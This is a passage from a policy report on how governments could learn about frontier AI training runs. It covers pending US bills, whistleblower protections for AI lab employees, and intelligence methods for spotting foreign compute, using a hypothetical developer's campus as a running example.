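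### Progress and rival bills

The House sent HB9925 to two committees, where it was still pending in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Kelley reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). His proposal followed an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face.

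The July version also met opposition because it would have overridden state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. The clause overriding state laws covered disclosures to a state about a model's training where they related to catastrophic risk, so it could have stopped California from requiring reports on training runs, even though the federal bill didn't require any itself.

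Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revision sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Two competing proposals appeared within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Officials would get a date near the end of training, when the developer applies, but the licence requirement doesn't by itself require notice when training starts.

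The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let CAISI limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The most obvious input is computing power, and CAISI couldn't enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each developer was using. Evaluators working in the same offices as the engineers would probably also hear about a major run. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. Officials could therefore have the power to stop a run months before there are evaluators in place who might tell them about it.

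Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill through the House but not to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules.

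California may act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state get the power to issue emergency shutdown orders and limit recursive self-improvement. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations starting in January. If legislators add a shutdown power but leave SB 53's filing requirements unchanged, the state's emergency office won't know which models are in training, which is the same problem as in section 8.

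### Proposals closer to a run report

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers show the government how much AI contributes to building new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). The group's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of AI research and to report any material change within four business days.

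These filings would measure how developers do research and how much human oversight remains. They wouldn't necessarily list training runs, but their schedule would work well for reporting them. If the start of a large run counted as a material change, Orrin would have to report a 16-day run at Larkfield within about six calendar days, leaving the government about ten days to act before the run ended. If the report also included the site and planned end date, it would answer an official's questions about where and when the run was underway.

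The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, goes much further. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI systems and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A department enforcing a ban on developing certain models would need to find forbidden training runs before they finished, including runs that developers did not intend to report. It would need developers' reports to know about lawful runs, and inspections or other outside evidence to find unreported ones.

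Developers' strongest objection to run reports is that they could reveal trade secrets. A start date and a cluster size would help a rival predict when a model was coming and roughly how much it cost. Confidential filing would address much of this concern. It might also be safer for developers than announcing their plans, because it gives competitors less information they could use to coordinate. In September, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

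Keeping the reports secret gets harder as more offices receive them. The FRONTIER Act would limit access in the Commerce Department to staff who need the information, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and risk summaries. If reports on training runs went through the same system, up to 50 more offices could hold a list of where the most valuable models were being trained, and a thief or saboteur would need to break into only one of those offices. Congress could let states see past runs while keeping the locations of current ones in a single federal office.

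The burden of a reporting law depends mostly on what it requires besides reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents supporters' argument that the act's spending thresholds spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. Safety frameworks, audits and resident evaluators take substantial work, while a notice of a run's site, size and dates would add very little.

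## Employees and whistleblowers

No American law now in force requires Orrin to tell officials that it has started a training run at Larkfield, but many of its employees would know within hours. Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500 people, though not all of them worked on the run itself. An insider could tell an official that a run has begun, what it is for, which sites it uses and when it should end.

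### What different insiders know

Few people know all of this, because their jobs show them different parts.

| Group | What they would know | What they might not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | The model, its purpose, the planned size and end date | Which buildings hold the chips |
| Infrastructure engineers | The cluster, the number of chips, whether the job is running right now | What the model is for |
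| Data center technicians and contractors | The address, the racks, how often chips fail | Which job the chips are doing |
| Utility staff | The site's load, hour by hour | The workload, and perhaps the tenant |
| Chip suppliers' staff | How many chips went where, and when | Anything that happened after installation |

Normally only researchers and infrastructure engineers could report that a particular run has begun. The other groups mostly know things that a government can also learn from permits, sales records and meters. But a technician at a secret site could reveal a building that appears in none of those records.

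Developers limit what each employee sees, mainly to stop leaks to rivals. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. Suppose Orrin gives its flagship the code name Heron. An infrastructure engineer sees that a job called Heron occupies 60,000 chips at Larkfield, but can't tell whether it is the flagship or a large experiment. A researcher knows that Heron is the flagship and should finish on 2 May, but uses software that doesn't show where the chips are. An official would need to hear from both to learn where the flagship is being trained and when it should finish.

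### Whom the law protects

People who report on their employer can lose their job, valuable shares or a work visa. American law protects some of them, depending on the state, their job and the subject of the report.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A violation of the law | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force |
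| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | A violation of the law, or a danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers' employees | AI safety concerns | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | A breach of the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a poorly handled danger, or a security lapse | Bill |

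SB 53's whistleblower section (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025) covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

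The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't make clear who counts as a covered employee. A broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The protection also requires an employment contract under California law, which a technician at Larkfield, in the Midwest, would probably not have.

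The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves another gap. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed it. Staff at a company that trains strong models with less computing power would have to rely on California's general law.

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so workers there depend on the state's general whistleblower law, which usually requires them to raise the problem with their employer before going to the government. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's SB 53 already requires almost the same thing, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirement as an advance on California.

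Congress has not yet added a federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. The employee would have to complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court only if the department reached no decision within 180 days.

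In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft protected employees and contractors only when they reported violations of federal law. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced a month later, dropped this protection. The bill kept a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report incidents, so an Orrin engineer could have sent a report but would have had no new protection from being fired for it.

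The European Union's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. It encrypts the reports and lets officials exchange messages with people who want to stay anonymous. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. An engineer in Texas could use the tool, but the directive works through member states' laws, so the engineer would probably have trouble using European law to challenge a dismissal by an American employer.

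### Reporting an undeclared but lawful run

Suppose Orrin starts a run of 10²⁶ operations at Larkfield on 16 April without telling any government, and this breaks no law. An engineer who works for Orrin under a California contract thinks officials should know and calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

California law probably wouldn't protect the engineer. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, the general law requires reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, and here there is no violation. SB 53 also covers dangers that involve no violation, but the existence of a large run doesn't by itself show a specific danger of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. New York's threshold is lower, but its law still requires a danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as drafted, would also not cover disclosures that show neither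 a violation nor a danger.

A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Orrin might therefore sue the engineer for breach of a confidentiality agreement, as well as fire them.

The result can change if one more fact is added:

| Additional fact | Would the law protect the engineer? |
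| --- | --- |
| Orrin skipped a review that its published safety framework requires before a large run | Yes, because a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks SB 53 |
| The engineer manages catastrophic risks and has good reason to think this model could cause one | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Orrin plans to sell the model in Europe and has missed the deadline to notify the Commission | Yes for an engineer employed in the EU, but probably not for one in California |
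| The government has ordered Orrin to stop the run | Very probably, because continuing would break the law |
| The engineer is a contractor | No, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee |

Congress could protect people who report undeclared runs without writing a new whistleblower law. If it required developers to declare large runs, failing to declare one would be a violation, and California's general whistleblower law would already cover any employee who reported it.

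CSET, the Georgetown research group, has proposed a secure line to a federal body such as CAISI or BIS for reporting when a company breaks its public commitments or threatens national security. People who used it would be protected from retaliation and might be paid. The line would cover some lawful training runs, such as one that a company had promised not to start, and would send reports to an office that understands the subject. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General, by contrast, has no clear mandate to act on a report when nobody has broken the law.

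### What insiders have disclosed so far

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

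Kokotajlo's case also shows that recovering lost pay may not be enough, because much of an AI researcher's wealth can be in shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend that Grassley's bill explicitly cover shares and immigration status, and that it protect staff at outside organisations that test models. Such definitions mattered a great deal under an earlier law on corporate fraud. According to two senators who helped write that law, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 retaliation cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

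In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

More recent dismissals may also discourage people from speaking, whatever the reasons for them. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 makes this somewhat easier, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report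 relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. In October, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the safety reports for 12 product launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

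Neither man is known to have revealed where or when a training run was taking place. Their warnings were about the companies' behavior, and disclosing a data center's address would have added legal risk without strengthening their argument. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" when it asked the Senate for binding safety standards that September, but it listed whistleblower protection as a further measure, not as part of the minimum. Officials may have received confidential tips about training runs without the public knowing.

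### How many tips arrive, and how soon

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs one of the largest whistleblower programmes. When a tip leads to a successful case worth more than $1 million, it pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 people. Most tips don't lead to a payment, and cases that succeed often take years.

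Fraud surveys give a better idea of how long wrongdoing lasts before anyone reports it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and just over half of those tips came from employees. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. These figures include only detected frauds, so they can't show how many stayed secret.

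A 12-month delay would be useless at Larkfield, where a run can finish in 16 days. But Orrin's engineers know about the run from the first day and its planners know weeks before, whereas an accountant may need months to notice a fraud. If one of them talks, officials could know within hours, or before the run starts. The delay then depends on how quickly somebody reads the tip and passes it to an office that can act. Internal reporting is much slower. SB 53 requires monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, and neither goes to the government.

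The chance of getting any tip at all depends on how many people know about the run. If each acts independently and has the same small chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one tip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each person's chance and n is the number of people:

| People who know about the run | If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | If each has a 1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
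| 200 | 18% | 87% |

Nobody knows the true rates, and colleagues don't decide independently. A public firing could silence all of them, and a resignation could encourage several to speak. The table still shows why a developer with something to hide would keep the group small. Silence from a small group is also weak evidence that no run is underway. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a secret run and hears nothing. If 20 people would know about the run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the official should lower the estimate only to 45 percent. With 200 people, the estimate should fall to 12 percent.

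A single tip also goes out of date. Orrin could pause the run or move it to another campus the next day, so officials need to stay in touch with their source. An employee who resigns in protest, as Coxon and Robinson did, loses access to the schedule and can say little about later runs.

### False reports, trade secrets and security

Some tips will be wrong. An angry employee might invent a run, or an honest one might mistake a large experiment for the flagship training run. After a dramatic resignation, an AI hotline could also receive thousands of messages from people with no connection to any developer. Officials can screen out many of these tips by checking whether the person works where they claim to. They can then compare the reported site and date with electricity readings and cloud bills, or ask Orrin for an explanation. Sending a letter because of a false tip does little harm, but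 a shutdown could cost Orrin millions of dollars a day, so a single unsupported report should not be enough for a stop order.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety groups, including ones funded by AI firms, think too much mandatory transparency could make it harder for companies to compete. But a tip about a run needn't include code or training methods, and California's *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so competitors can't get them that way.

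Security is a more serious objection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection among four ways to check developers' claims, but warns that even basic information about location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic secrets. A spy who learned where Orrin was training its flagship model would know which building to target. Developers therefore have good reason to discipline staff who share such details carelessly. But banning all disclosures wouldn't remove the risk, because an engineer with no safe way to tell the government might tell a newspaper, and spies would then learn the location too.

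## What intelligence agencies can collect, at home and abroad

Intelligence agencies can recruit a developer's employees, intercept its messages or photograph the site, including in countries where an American subpoena has no force. They don't have to wait for an employee to call a whistleblower hotline. They keep their best methods secret, so public evidence gives only a lower bound on what they can see.

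### Five kinds of collection

If a foreign developer had a campus identical to Larkfield and told nobody what it was doing there, an intelligence agency could try to learn the five facts in several ways.

| Kind of collection | Example | What it could establish | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human sources | An engineer who works for the developer | All five facts | The source may lose access or be wrong |
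| Intercepted communications | A message about a job that crashed overnight | Tenant, training, the particular run | Somebody has to find and understand it in time |
| Imagery | New chillers beside a hall | The site, and probably AI chips | Rarely shows the tenant or the workload |
| Physical measurement | Heat or power draw | That the site is active, sometimes that it is training | Often needs a sensor close to the site |
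| Financial and customs data | A large payment for servers | Chips, sometimes the tenant | Shows a purchase, not what the buyer does with it |

Only the first two could normally identify a particular run. Many people could be sources. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a secretive state could vet its staff carefully, and automating AI research could reduce the number of people involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking, to check that they haven't joined a secret project.

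Trade data are better for finding chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for surges in a region's chip imports that its declared data centers can't explain. As a precedent, they cite Blue Lantern, a State Department programme that checks buyers of American arms before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But import records don't show chips that a country makes itself. Banks' reports of suspicious transactions can reveal a hidden buyer, but the payment may come months before the training run.

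Wasil and colleagues also propose estimating a site's computing from grid data obtained by espionage. If those readings were taken often enough, they might show the regular rise and fall in power use during a training run.

### How far to trust the feasibility ratings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. These ratings are judgements about how soon an agency could start looking for AI sites, not how likely it would be to find one. A "high" rating means that the authors know of no major technological hurdle, and the estimates assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper calls these assumptions very optimistic and expresses low confidence in most of the ratings.

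Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are more cautious. They treat national intelligence as one of six ways to verify an agreement. They see an advantage in that it may work without the other side's cooperation, but they call its effectiveness unclear. They leave intelligence out of their table of open research problems, partly because their own research was unclassified. Wasil and colleagues relied on published literature and informal interviews. None of the three papers tested a method against a hidden data center or training run.

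All three recommend combining methods, which raises the chance of detecting a site. If three methods each have a 40 percent chance of revealing a site, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. The true figure would be lower because the methods aren't fully independent. A developer that keeps a project small reduces the number of possible sources, messages and payments all at once.

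Intelligence is also hard to use as public proof, because publishing the evidence may expose its source. If an agency withholds the evidence, everyone else has to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other.

### What Washington said about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. Investors were clearly surprised, but American agencies may not have been. They haven't said what they knew beforehand.

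An agency watching for enormous sites, or for runs above the legal thresholds, would have had no reason to look at V3. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained the model on 2,048 chips, which need only two or three megawatts. Based on the model's published size and training data, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold.

Nvidia held some of the evidence about R1 in California. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in a letter that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800 chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the committee obtained the documents from Nvidia itself. This did not require espionage, but the letter came a year after the model.

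The public record is better for DeepSeek's next major model. On 10 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing it on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first passed inspection in data centers outside China, and smugglers then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Export records would therefore have shown the chips in the wrong country.

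On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its unreleased model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official wouldn't say how the government knew.

This statement is unusually strong evidence that the American government can learn about a foreign run, because it touched on all five facts. It is weak evidence that the government can learn in time, because the official described the training as having already happened and the report gives no start date, end date or number of chips. The information could have come from a spy, an intercepted message, a supplier or the same people who had talked to The Information ten weeks earlier. Agencies might also have known for months without saying so. DeepSeek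 released V4, presumably the model in question, in April.

In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* then added technical evidence. The pattern of a model's random starting values depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern remain in the finished parameters. The investigators searched for the settings and hardware that would reproduce these traces, and found that six recent Chinese models, including two versions of V4, matched Blackwell chips. The method gave the correct answer for each of 24 other models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

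The match identifies the chip that created the starting values, and that chip probably also did the training. The match doesn't show where the chip was. The method also needs published parameters, so it can't reveal a run in progress.

The investigators' estimates of cluster size matter more for detection. They think the runs behind five of the models each needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, although the possible range extends to 8,000. Three thousand Blackwells equal about 7,500 H100s, too few for public researchers to reliably recognise the site from above. At 35 percent utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, a fifth of the American threshold.

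### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

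The advisory says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies published this within about two months of K3's release in July. DeepSeek's copying had been going on since at least late 2024, nearly two years before the advisory. In both cases the advisory dates the copying but not the training, and it doesn't say where either company trained its models.

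It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as printed can't all be right, so an official should be careful about using them to reconstruct a training run.

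The agencies didn't need a source inside China to learn about distillation, because the requests go to American companies' servers. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar allegations months earlier. The companies' logs could provide some warning of a training run, since a developer often collects data before training on it, but training might start the next day or six months later.

### Capacity estimates and collection priorities

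Official estimates of China's computing power are rare and broad. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Such a figure helps to estimate the most computing power China can build with its own chips. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and it doesn't show where any of the chips are.

Public statements show what the agencies have been told to look for, but not how well they can find it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked them to prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. In March 2026 the intelligence community called China the "most capable competitor" in AI in its annual threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included a classified annex in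 its November report on Chinese models, so Congress's published findings omit some of what it has seen.

### A reactor that took six years to recognise

In one case from nuclear monitoring, Syria began building a secret reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was. They concluded that it was a reactor only in the spring of 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside it. Israel bombed it that September.

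The International Atomic Energy Agency received the American evidence in April 2008, seven years after construction began and seven months after the bombing. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations this way, from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

The comparison with reactors is useful for hidden sites. A large data center, like a reactor, takes years to build, and a photograph of the outside may not show what it is for, but a good source inside can tell an agency its purpose.

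The Syrian reactor precedent doesn't hold for training runs. The reactor wasn't yet operating after six years, so discovering it late still left time to act. In six years, Larkfield could complete more than 130 runs of 16 days each. Bombing the reactor also destroyed what Syria had built, but a trained model could survive an attack if copies were stored elsewhere.

Nuclear work leaves physical residue as well. Inspectors who visited al-Kibar in June 2008 found uranium particles, even though Syria had cleared the site. A finished training run leaves no such residue in the building. Chips and storage drives may hold records of the run, but the operator can erase most of those records.

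### Why American developers are harder to spy on

The CIA and NSA could try almost all of these methods on Larkfield's foreign twin, but they can do much less at Larkfield itself. In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee documented that U.S. agencies had spied on Americans for years. In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which put a special court in charge of most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

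Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, adds a restriction that fits Orrin almost exactly. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of "United States persons", a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States. An American developer's training run in the Midwest is a domestic activity, even if it is important to national security.

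| What the agency wants | Foreign developer abroad | Orrin at Larkfield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures from above | No court order | Generally no court order, but intelligence agencies need an approved domestic purpose |
| Engineers' messages | No court order for each target, if the targets are foreigners abroad | A criminal warrant or a FISA order |
| A source inside | The CIA can recruit one | The FBI can use informants for an authorised purpose |
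| Bank or utility records | Whatever an agency or ally can obtain | Consent where the law allows it, or a legal demand such as a subpoena |
| Entry to the halls | The host country's permission, unless agents enter secretly | Orrin's consent or, usually, a warrant |

The row about messages is the hardest. To get a FISA order, the government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For a criminal warrant, it needs probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If Orrin is an ordinary company carrying out a lawful run, neither condition holds, so the government would have no legal ground for either. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise FISA surveillance for up to seven days before a judge approves it, but the government still needs probable cause.

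Foreigners abroad get much less protection. Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008 and must periodically renew, the court approves general procedures and the agencies choose the individual targets. They may not target a foreigner to reach an American. If an Orrin engineer writes to a foreign target, the agencies may collect that message, but other rules limit what they can do with it.

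Observing a site from outside is easier. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* that the Environmental Protection Agency didn't need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from an airplane. In 2001 the Court required a warrant for thermal imaging of a private home. A data center is much more like the chemical plant, so a thermal flight over Larkfield would probably be lawful, though the Court hasn't decided such a case.

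As a result, US intelligence agencies have more legal freedom to look for training runs abroad than at home, even though the United States hosts most of the largest AI sites. Putting the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the White House's AI task force didn't change this, because the appointment gave the agencies no new power over American companies.

Congress could loosen the rules, but there are good reasons not to. An agency that could read a developer's messages to find a training run would also see the company's trade secrets, legal advice and employees' private opinions. And the government has less need to spy at home, where it can require reports. If Congress made deliberate concealment of a large run a crime, investigators could also ask a judge for a search warrant once they had good evidence of concealment, which might come from a tip or a mismatch in the electricity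 records.

Other governments set different limits on collection. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so its agencies can collect much more freely from Chinese developers. The European Union has no spy service of its own, so the Commission would depend on what member states' agencies chose to share.

American limits on domestic spying don't bind foreign spies. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A foreign service with a source at Orrin could know the flagship's schedule even if no official in Washington had asked for it.
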